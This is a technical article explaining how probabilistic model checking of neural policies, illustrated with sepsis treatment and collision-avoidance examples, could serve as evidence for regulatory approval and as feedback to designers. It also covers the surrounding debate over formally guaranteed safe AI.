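# Probabilistic model checking of neural policies as evidence for regulatory approval and as feedback to designers

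## Approving a neural policy by checking it against a model

A neural policy is a neural network that takes in a description of a system's current situation and chooses an action, such as a collision-avoidance advisory for a pilot or a drug dose for a patient. Probabilistic model checking is a set of methods for computing how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement, given a mathematical model of the system that includes chance. For a neural policy, these methods compute the probability that the network, acting in a modelled environment, will cause a crash, a death or another outcome that the requirement rules out.

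In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) set out one way to check a neural policy against a model. In an extended version two years later, they said the results could be useful to a public authority deciding whether to approve the system and to the network's designers.

### The authority and the applicant

A certification authority is the public body that decides whether a system may enter service. The applicant is the party that designs the system and asks for approval. In European civil aviation, the authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the applicant has to show that the design meets the rules.

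EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the process into four steps. First, the applicant presents its project, and the safety and environmental requirements in force at the date of application become the "certification basis". Second, the applicant proposes a method of showing that the design meets each requirement. A method that EASA accepts is called a means of compliance. Third, the applicant demonstrates compliance through analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests, while EASA's experts review documents and witness tests in a level of detail that depends on the risk. Fourth, EASA issues the certificate if the demonstration satisfies its experts. Certifying the Airbus A321XLR, a variant of an existing airliner with a new fuel tank in the fuselage, involved 900 flight test hours and more than 500 certification documents, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*.

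Under the EU rules in EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, an applicant must cover the product, its intended use and its operating limits, and propose the means of compliance. The applicant also assesses how likely it is that a breach of the requirements has gone unnoticed and how much that would matter, and uses this assessment to propose how far EASA should be involved in the checking. EASA therefore relies on the applicant's evidence for what it does not re-examine, so it matters a good deal whether an outsider can check that evidence.

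Applicants usually seek approval for airborne software by following a standard called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. They must satisfy a list of objectives that depends on the level assigned to the software, and submit records that prove they have done so. EASA's guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017) recognises the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. An applicant may use another method if it ensures equivalent safety and EASA approves it for the product in question. This option matters for neural networks because the standard suits them poorly.

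### Where the usual software review breaks down

Conventional airborne software begins with written requirements. Engineers trace the code back to them and measure how much of it their tests run. If a program has a branch for altitudes below 1,000 feet and no test goes that low, the coverage measurement shows that the branch was never run.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains how using a trained network affects each of these steps. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know certification from the applicant's side. The network's behaviour comes from its training data, not from a list of "shall" statements. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have no meaning that a reviewer could match to a requirement. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree,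 so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, and the figure is no evidence of thorough testing. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, who studied a network that detects airport runway signs, also found several key aspects of machine learning incompatible with existing design assurance standards.

A reviewer can still examine what the network does. When Collins sought approval for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, it gave the US Federal Aviation Administration descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process, along with test results. Such tests compare outputs with the right answers, so they are weaker evidence about a policy whose actions change the situations it meets next. If an aircraft turns slightly late, for example, the policy must make its next decision from a position the designers may never have tested.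 To judge such a policy, a reviewer needs some description of how the world responds to its actions.

### A patient in four states

The environment in which a policy acts is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It specifies what could follow from each action, but not which action is taken.

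Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a very small one, a simplified sketch of treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a0 | survival with probability 0.3, middle state with 0.7 |
| Start | a1 | middle state with probability 0.4, death with 0.6 |
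| Middle | a0 | survival with probability 0.8, death with 0.2 |
| Survival, death | none to choose | the patient stays there |

The model behind the sketch has 717 states and 25 possible treatments, but four states are enough to show the method.

A policy is a function π that fills in the missing decisions by assigning an action to each state. A neural policy usually takes measurements as input, not the state's label, so Gross adds an observation function O that maps each state s to the network's numerical inputs. The chosen action is then π(O(s)). In the example, the inputs would be the patient's blood pressure, laboratory values and so on, and the output would be a0 or a1. Only the starting state offers a real choice, so there are two policies to compare.

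Once the policy fixes the action in every state, the model becomes the induced Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. Its probability of moving from s to s′ is T(s, π(O(s)), s′). Building the chain amounts to keeping only the rows of the table that the policy uses.

The requirement needs the same precision, so it is written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of a course of events. A PCTL property has the form P∼p(ψ), where ψ describes a course of events, p is a probability and ∼ is a comparison such as ≤ or ≥. The diamond ◇ means "eventually", so P≥0.85(◇ survival) is the requirement that the patient eventually reaches survival with probability at least 0.85. To compute the probability itself, one writes P=?(◇ survival). The operator U, for "until", restricts what may happen on the way.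 For example, ¬middle U survival covers only the patients who survive without passing through the middle state.

The calculation runs backwards from the end. From survival, the probability of eventually surviving is 1, and from death it is 0. From the middle state it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. That leaves the start:

- A policy that chooses a0 gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.
- A policy that chooses a1 gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.32.

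Suppose the authority has set an acceptance threshold of 0.85, the lowest survival probability it allows. The first policy passes and the second fails by a wide margin. For larger chains, a model checker solves the same kind of equation for all states together. Each state's value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities.

The first policy passes narrowly, and the result depends on the probabilities in the table as much as on the network. If the true chance of surviving from the middle state were 0.78 instead of 0.80, the policy would score 0.846 and fail, even with the same network weights.

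### Right output, reachable harm, probable harm

Much of the work on verifying neural networks checks whether the output is right for a given set of inputs, which is a narrower question than survival. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call this step-wise verification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their example, a robot can go forward, left or right, and there is an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier searches all sensor readings within a small distance of the expected one for any that would make the network drive forward, or proves that none exists. Step-wise verification doesn't need a model of the environment, and its tools are the most mature in the field.

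In the patient example, a step-wise proof could establish that the network picks a0 for all measurements close to those of a typical patient at the start. An authority would have good reason to want this proof, since it rules out a small measurement error changing the decision to a1. But someone has to know beforehand that a0 is the right choice, because that depends on what happens to patients afterwards, which the network's weights do not contain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes tools that verify a single pass through a network from probabilistic model checking of neural controllers in a closed loop, where each action helps to determine the next input.

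One can also try to prove that a bad state is unreachable. In the survey's version of the robot problem, where the environment is known and deterministic, safety means that no path from any permitted starting point enters a collision state. Such a proof is worth more than a low probability because it holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes every transition that can really occur. No such proof is possible in the sepsis example, because death is reachable under both policies. Both fail the check, although one saves 86 patients in 100 and the other saves 32. The same will happen wherever even the best action can fail by chance.

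The two policies differ in how likely they are to reach the bad state. In the example, the probability of death is 0.14 under a0 and 0.68 under a1. *PrIC3*, a 2020 paper on verifying MDPs, compares the requirement that bad states are unreachable with the requirement that the maximal probability of reaching them is at most some limit λ. "Maximal" means the worst case over all policies, so once the policy is fixed, there is only one probability.

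Checking single decisions also doesn't show how risk accumulates over time. If a policy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error at each step, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one over a thousand steps.

The three kinds of result can support one another, and an authority might reasonably want a step-wise proof as well as a probability. But only the probability can be compared directly with a requirement that allows some failures and specifies how many.

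### A network from another party

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) begins with a network that one party has developed and another has received. If the task can be written as an MDP, the recipient can let the network make the choices that the MDP leaves open and analyse the resulting Markov chain. The paper suggests that this analysis could also serve a certification authority that has to approve the system, and the network's own designers, who could treat the results as feedback while they work. These suggestions are the origin of the two uses. The paper's introduction describes the first as quality assurance and the second as an assessment of the learning pipeline, and a later section works through examples of each.

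The network serves as what they call an action oracle. The checking program presents a state, the network returns an action, and the program moves on to a next state. Nobody has to interpret the weights or know how the designers trained the network, which gets round the traceability problem. Instead of tracing a requirement to a piece of code, the analyst tests it against behaviour. (Gros and colleagues estimate the probability from simulated runs, which is statistical model checking, and they try the method on a simple driving game.)

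When the network is used as an oracle, it can return an action that is not available in the current state, which the hand calculation did not account for. Gros and colleagues count this as a defect rather than substituting the network's highest-ranked available action. They add a state to the model, and a run in which the network chooses an unavailable action moves to that state and stays there.

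If a network chooses a0 at the start of the sepsis example and then a1 in the middle state, where the table has no a1, three patients in ten survive and the runs for the other seven stall. The probability of death is zero, so the policy would meet a requirement that limited only deaths, even though it stops treating most patients. It fails the survival requirement, because its probability of survival is 0.3 and the requirement is 0.85. Gros and colleagues likewise treat reaching the goal in their driving game as a stronger test than not crashing, since a car that never moves does not crash.

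In the paper's approval scenario, analysts test the network under harsher conditions than it met in training and find that it does poorly. They can relax the test, or reject the network and request retraining. To decide, it helps to know how well any policy could do. A model checker can compute this from the same MDP, without the network, as the maximum achievable probability, Pmax. In the sepsis example, Pmax(◇ survival) is 0.86, so a network that chooses a0 is already as good as the model allows. If the authority required 0.90, every network would fail and retraining would not help. Approval would require a better treatment or a lower threshold.

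Designers can run the same tests the authority would run, and retrain the network if it fails. They can also break the result down by starting state to see where the network performs poorly. *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, the group's project page, describes using such information to retrain a network in one area of the map. An overall score from training would not necessarily identify that area.

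Bacci and Parker (2020) developed another early version of this computation. Their paper *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2020, three months after the first paper by Gros and colleagues, presents techniques for verifying learned policies with PRISM, an established probabilistic model checker. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a systematic review, includes the black-box method of Gros and colleagues in its survey of model checking.

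The proposal still lacks detail that regulators would need. The analysts in the 2022 paper are imaginary, and the paper does not specify who would write the model, who would choose the threshold or whether the authority would repeat the applicant's calculation. It also assumes that the network takes the model's states directly as input, as a controller takes speed and position. A network that takes camera images would need a further function linking the states to the images, and Gros and colleagues leave that case to future work. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) identifies the basic condition, which is that the decision problem needs a formal model that a computer can execute, although the network may stay a black box. The patient's model was a table of four rows, but for an aircraft or an intensive care unit someone has to find the states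 and justify the probabilities.

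## Building the environment model and stating the requirement

The states and probabilities of an environment model can come from engineers' assumptions or from records of past events. A model of two aircraft on a collision course relies almost entirely on assumptions, while a model of patients with sepsis relies on hospital records. The two kinds of model go wrong in different ways, which affects how far an authority could trust a probability computed from either.

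### Pilots who accelerate the wrong way

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X, a newer family of systems, picks its advisories from a large table of numbers. VerticalCAS is an open-source research system, loosely modelled on the part of ACAS X that handles climbs and descents, with small neural networks in place of the table. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment model for checking these networks.

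A state in this model consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time left until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advisory. Each step lasts one second. Given the two accelerations, ordinary mechanics determines the next altitude and speeds, so all the chance in the model comes from the accelerations. The intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8 or not at all, each with probability 1/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the pilot's own aircraft behaves like this:

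| Acceleration of own aircraft | Probability |
|---|---|
| g/3 upwards | 0.5 |
| g/2 upwards | 0.3 |
| g/3 downwards | 0.2 |

That makes nine possible combinations each second. When the intruder is just below, the worst combination is the intruder accelerating upwards while the pilot's own aircraft accelerates downwards, which has probability 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.067.

Katz and colleagues made the aircraft respond to the previous advisory instead of the current one to represent a short delay. They also included the 20% chance of accelerating against the advisory because pilots make mistakes. Over Überlingen in 2002, for example, TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend and collided with an aircraft whose pilot was following TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012)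 connects the accident with the deterministic model behind TCAS, which did not account for variation in how pilots respond.

The 20% figure is still an assumption. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of recorded advisories in which pilots responded with an overall probability of 0.56. The two figures can't be compared directly, because 0.56 applies to a whole advisory and 20% to a single second. The VerticalCAS model draws the pilot's behaviour afresh every second, so five wrong-way seconds in a row have a probability of 0.2⁵, about one in 3,000. But a crew that has decided to obey the controller will probably keep descending. If one crew in five did that throughout an encounter, the share of wrong-way seconds would still be 20%, but the probability of five in a row would be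 one in five. The assumption that seconds are independent may therefore matter more than the 20% figure, and it is much easier to overlook.

### Seventeen thousand patients, 716 states

The *ICU-Sepsis* model (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) takes its probabilities from hospital records. Gross checked a version of this model with one more state. The records cover about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. Choudhary et al. cut each stay into four-hour blocks and used a clustering algorithm to group blocks with similar measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory values. Each group became a state. An action combines a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each has five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions.

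Each transition probability is one count divided by another. If doctors gave a treatment 50 times to patients in one state, and in 10 of those cases the patient was in a certain other state four hours later, that transition has probability 0.2. Choudhary and colleagues excluded any treatment that doctors had used fewer than about 20 times in a state, because the fraction would be too unreliable. Earlier work had set that limit at five.

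One way to test such a model is to run it under the doctors' own treatment habits and compare the outcomes with the records. Survival is 0.78 in the model and 0.77 in the data, but the average stay is 9.22 blocks (about 37 hours) in the model and 13.27 blocks (about 53 hours) in the data. The model may underestimate the stay because it treats patients in the same group as identical, when they differ in ways that affect what happens next. An authority that wanted a limit on time in intensive care should not rely on this model, even though its survival figure is close to the data.

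Rare treatments are a bigger difficulty for checking a neural policy. If the policy chooses a treatment that Choudhary and colleagues excluded, the model moves the patient to the next state as though the policy had picked at random among the common treatments. This is convenient in the benchmark for learning algorithms that they built, but in an approval it would hide the errors the authority is looking for, because a dose that no doctor would give gets the average result of doses that doctors did give. Even a policy that acts at random achieves a survival probability of 0.78, the same as the doctors. Sending unavailable actions to a failure state, as Gros and colleagues do, would be much safer here.

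Counts also show what followed a treatment, which may differ from what it caused. Doctors tend to give more vasopressor to sicker patients. If the measurements miss part of what the doctor saw, the drug will look more harmful than it is, and data from more patients won't correct that. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to draw conclusions about treating actual patients.

### From a written rule to a formula

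A rule such as "the system shall prevent near mid-air collisions" is not precise enough for a model checker to use. Someone first has to define the bad event in terms of the model's states, decide which sequences of events the rule covers, and set a probability.

In aviation, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Katz and colleagues translate this into a set of states, N, with zero seconds left until horizontal separation is lost and an altitude difference below 100 feet. They write the event as "eventually N". With a limit of, say, one in a thousand, the corresponding PCTL property is P≤0.001(◇ N). This translation covers only the instant at which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. If one slowly overtakes the other and they stay that close for several seconds, a loss of vertical separation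 in the third second doesn't count.

The "until" operator, U, can express rules about what must not happen before a given event. Pilots lose trust in a system that tells them to climb and then to descend, so a rule might be that an advisory should not reverse before the conflict is over. With a required probability of at least 0.95, this is written P≥0.95(¬reversal U clear). A run satisfies ¬reversal U clear only if it reaches "clear", so an endless conflict without a reversal counts as a failure. The analyst also has to start from states with an active alert, because a run that begins clear of conflict satisfies the formula immediately.

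The choice of operator can change the verdict on a policy. In the four-state sepsis example, the better policy scores 0.86 on ◇ survival but only 0.3 on ¬middle U survival. A time limit also changes the requirement. In ICU-Sepsis, where a step is four hours, ◇≤18 survival means reaching the survival state within three days.

Some rules require changes to the model itself. Choudhary and colleagues point out that vasopressor doses should change gradually, because abrupt changes can be dangerous. The state must include the previous dose if the analyst is to check that doses never change by more than one level at a time, just as the VerticalCAS state includes the previous advisory. The "survival" label in ICU-Sepsis is based on mortality within 90 days, so checking a rule about leaving hospital alive would require going back to the records.

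### Where the threshold comes from

Civil aviation has numerical limits for failures of aircraft systems, which depend on how bad the consequences would be. In EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes they are:

| Class of failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

The last figure is based partly on accident records and partly on a convention for dividing up the risk. The records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million flight hours for all the systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.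 The resulting threshold was meant for equipment that breaks down, whereas a neural network may give a bad advisory while working exactly as built.

A threshold can also come from the system being replaced. Stroeve and colleagues explain that a new collision-avoidance design has to perform better than the existing one under realistic conditions. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a risk ratio of about 0.09 for TCAS and 0.048 for an early version of ACAS X, so the new system cut the remaining risk by nearly half. With this kind of comparison, the authority does not have to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms, but the threshold depends on the level of risk people tolerated before.

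A limit per flight hour and a probability from a model like VerticalCAS are in different units. The model starts when another aircraft is already close, so its result is a risk per encounter. The conversion is

risk per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × risk per encounter.

If an aircraft has one dangerous encounter per 1,000 flight hours, a risk of one in a thousand per encounter is one in a million per hour. Reaching one in a billion per hour would require a risk of one in a million per encounter. In airspace with ten times as many encounters, the same network would have ten times the hourly risk. A limit on collisions needs a further factor, the fraction of near mid-air collisions that become collisions. The risk ratio avoids the conversion to hourly risk because the number of encounters cancels out when both systems face the same ones.

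The mix of encounters affects the overall probability. Katz and colleagues compute a separate probability for each starting state, and to combine them into one figure per encounter, an analyst has to know how often each starting state occurs. Near mid-air collisions are too rare to estimate these frequencies directly. With funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, used a large amount of radar data to build a statistical model of encounters in US airspace. So even a model that begins with assumed accelerations needs data before an analyst can compare its result with a threshold.

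### When the probabilities are uncertain

Suppose the evidence in the sepsis example shows only that the chance of surviving from the middle state, given as 0.8, lies between 0.75 and 0.85. The chance of survival under the better policy then lies between 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.895. If the authority requires 0.85, this evidence isn't enough to decide whether the policy passes. It passes only if the true chance of surviving from the middle state is at least about 0.786.

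Settling this takes more data than one might expect. If 16 of 20 patients survived from the middle state, a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, which puts overall survival between 0.71 and 0.94. Twenty cases is roughly the minimum for a treatment in ICU-Sepsis. Narrowing the first interval to 0.75–0.85 takes about 250 patients, and distinguishing 0.8 from 0.786 takes about 3,000, for just one of the thousands of numbers in the model.

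An interval Markov decision process handles such ranges for all transitions together by giving each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single value. The calculation still runs backwards from the end, but it runs once for the lowest survival probability and once for the highest. For the lowest, the model checker first gives each successor state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the successors with the worst chance of survival, up to their maximums. For the highest, it assigns the remainder to the successors with the best chance first. If the 0.3 at the start of the example could also be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, the result would widen to between 0.8125 and 0.9025.

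In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) use interval models of this kind with an extended version of the model checker PRISM. They compute an upper limit on the probability of failure within a set number of steps and compare it with a threshold. Their intervals account for policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary among the real states grouped into one abstract state. The same calculation works for intervals that come from limited data, but the limit is then guaranteed only if the intervals contain the true values. If an analyst uses 2,000 separate 95% intervals, about 100 of them will probably miss the true value. To be confident that all of them hold at once, the analyst has to widen each one, which makes the final answer less decisive.

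There is also a rough bound that needs only one number, e, the largest total variation distance between the model's next-step probabilities and the real ones. This is the most by which the two can differ on the probability of any set of next states. Over H steps, the probability of any outcome can then differ by at most H × e. To see why, imagine the model and the real world running side by side and making the same move whenever possible. They have the same outcome unless they separate. At each step they separate with probability at most e, so they separate within H steps with probability at most H × e. A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar argument to show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps.

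This bound is easy to use but often too loose to be useful. A stay in ICU-Sepsis lasts about ten steps, so an error of 0.01 per step could shift survival by 0.1, which is the whole difference between the best possible policy (0.88) and a random one (0.78). VerticalCAS covers up to 40 seconds. If pilots accelerate the wrong way with probability 0.25 instead of 0.20, then e is 0.05 and the bound is 40 × 0.05 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't differ by more than 1. The interval calculation is tighter because it accounts for where an error occurs. In the sepsis example, an error of 0.05 in the middle state shifts survival by only 0.035, while the rough bound for two steps is 0.1.

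The rough bound has one advantage over intervals around known transitions, which is that e can include the probability of events that nobody put in the model, such as a third aircraft, although someone still has to estimate that probability.

### Who can vouch for a model

Collision avoidance already has official models. Stroeve and colleagues describe standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that specify how large sensor errors are, how a standard pilot responds and what encounters look like. These standards give applicants a common starting point, but they are not necessarily accurate. The standard pilot is deterministic, so every simulated pilot obeys after the same delay. ICAO also uses larger altitude errors than the technical standards for TCAS and ACAS X do. When Stroeve and colleagues simulated random sensor errors and varied pilot responses, the probability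 of a near mid-air collision was among the results most affected.

Medicine has a precedent for accepting a simulated population. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin controllers. The simulator contained 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who differed in how their bodies handled glucose and insulin. A developer could test a controller on all of them before asking to try it on people.

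The FDA accepted the simulator for one stage of testing, and trials on people still had to follow. Diabetes is also unusually well suited to simulation, because researchers can measure a patient's glucose every few minutes and compare the whole curve with the simulated one, while a sepsis patient provides only one outcome, survival or death. For a neural policy, the most useful part of this precedent may be that university researchers developed the simulator and many developers could use it, so an applicant did not have to supply both the controller and the simulator used to test it.

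Nuclear licensing is closer to probabilistic model checking, since the result is a computed probability of disaster. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace how equipment and operators might then fail, and add up the probabilities to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. The first large US study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

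The method stayed in use, with more checks. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely to complement its existing engineering rules. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, an operator who wants to change a plant can argue that the change raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year, which the NRC treats as very small. A companion guide, 1.200, explains how to show that the assessment is good enough, mainly through peer review against an industry standard. Each plant has its own model, so the NRC relies on a common standard for how to build a model and on reviewers who did not build it, whereas the FDA could approve one model for everybody.

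Sepsis policies have neither arrangement, and the official models for collision avoidance are older than the neural networks. Scientists had also studied how the systems in both precedents work for decades. It is much less clear whether anyone could write an acceptable model for an AI system that deals with people, software and institutions at once.

### The dispute over open-ended systems

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should meet the same standards as aircraft and nuclear plants. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model (here called an environment model), a formal safety specification, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification within the model. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, level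 3 is a probabilistic model of causes that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, and where people are too hard to predict, it can contain a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to cover. Second, an AI system that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would itself need to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible by the time such a system exists. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them visible. The second answer seems to me the weakest basis for approval, because a system's ability to predict the world doesn't give an authority a model it can read.

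In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has "just moved" the problem of safety "around a bit". Someone now has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. The talk's main example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write the model that such a proof requires.

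Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied early in 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a model can be vague and still be right. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is enough to prove that nothing overheats at 60. For viruses, it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and to refuse everything that might, without simulating a whole body. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. In a comment under the post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the DNA proposal, adds that the DNA proposal never required machines to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to prove that it keeps to the list.

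These replies narrow the question, but the sepsis example shows that the resulting answer can be too imprecise to use. If nothing were known about the middle state, a sound model could put survival there between 0 and 1. Overall survival would then lie between 0.3 and 1, a correct range but too wide to show whether survival meets a threshold of 0.85. The disagreement is largely about whether models of open-ended settings can be cautious enough to be correct and still precise enough to support a decision. A further comment, apparently from Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses the idea that they can. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct a cautious model of human psychology, given that Ammann wants the method to cover AI systems able to exploit it.

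The two sides are closer on scope than their language suggests. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The comment attributed to Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates retreat to such closed fields when discussing feasibility but speak of AI in general to explain why the work matters. It also argues that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That objection is less convincing because a guarantee holds only within the model, and a monitor can detect when the world departs from the model and switch to a simpler backup controller.

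The comment also called for a demonstration project. A programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) might have supplied one. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) dropped plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary progress in AI to produce many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA later announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme's applied work would move from physical systems towards cybersecurity. Software is easier to describe exactly than a power grid or a hospital, so success in cybersecurity would leave the objection about modelling the physical world mostly unanswered.

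In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) agrees with the critics that explicit, finite models are impractical for open-ended settings, and proposes that AI systems should learn models that a verifier can analyse. In one example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked. A language model rewrites the robot's environment model as a program for a probabilistic model checker. The checker tests the program against the specification and returns any errors for correction. The robot would also keep an estimate of how reliable each part of its model is, so that it could treat a rarely used shortcut as uncertified until it had more data on forklift traffic there. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its approach would change what an authority has to approve, because a robot that rewrites its model during operation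 is no longer using the one the reviewers examined.

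## Checking a policy on a finite model, by enumeration or by sampling

An analyst who has a PCTL property and an environment model with finitely many states can compute the probability in two ways. Enumeration builds the whole induced Markov chain and solves its equations, as in the hand calculation for the sepsis patient. Sampling simulates many runs and counts how many meet the requirement. Enumeration gives the more certain answer, but sampling still works when the chain is too large to store.

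### Building the chain one query at a time

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that builds the chain by querying the network and then passes it to Storm, an established probabilistic model checker. (Dennis Gross, who also did the sepsis study, is not the Timo Gros of deep statistical model checking.) The construction has five steps:

1. Begin at the starting state.
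2. Convert the state into the network's inputs and ask the network for an action.
3. Look up where that action can lead in the environment model, and add those transitions to the chain with their probabilities. Ignore every other action.
4. Do the same for each new state, skipping any that are already in the chain or cannot affect the property.
5. When no new states remain, pass the chain and the PCTL property to Storm, which computes the probability.

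In the four-state sepsis example, a policy that always chooses a0 needs only two queries, one in the start state and one in the middle state, and the chain omits the row for a1. Storm never handles the network itself, so the network's size and type affect only how long each query takes.

On the full sepsis model, Gross tested a network with four layers of 512 neurons. The MDP has 112,821 transitions and the induced chain has 35,045. Both have 717 states, because a patient can still reach every state under this policy. The reduction is larger when the policy controls more of what happens. In a taxi example from the 2022 paper, the MDP has 8,576 states and the chain has only 252, because a taxi following a sensible policy never reaches most of the states in the MDP.

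Storm computed a survival probability of 0.8751 for the sepsis policy, the highest that any policy can achieve in this model. The figure is an average over incoming patients, because the 717th state, which Gross added, draws each patient's first condition according to the hospital's admission records. Solving the equations also gives a probability for every other state, so an authority could see the survival chances of each group of patients.

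COOL-MC can also check what happens if the system's sensors are coarser than those the network trained with. If the taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, for example, the tool allows any action at these levels that the network would choose at one of the three. This leaves some choices open, so Storm computes a best and a worst case instead of a single probability. If the worst case still meets the acceptance threshold, the applicant can use the coarser, cheaper gauge.

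### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the construction to such policies. The program follows every action that has a probability above zero and weights its transitions accordingly:

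T̂(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Suppose a sepsis policy chooses a0 at the start with probability 0.9 and a1 with probability 0.1. The patient then reaches survival directly with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the middle state with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. The overall probability of survival is 0.27 + 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.806, which is below the threshold of 0.85.

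The original version of COOL-MC followed only the policy's most likely action. In this example it would have followed a0, computed 0.86 and passed the policy. Gross and Spieker found a much larger error in Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. Following only the most likely action gave a collision probability of 0, while the true probability in the model was 1. Because the property had no time limit, even a small chance of a bad move can add up to near certainty if it keeps recurring.

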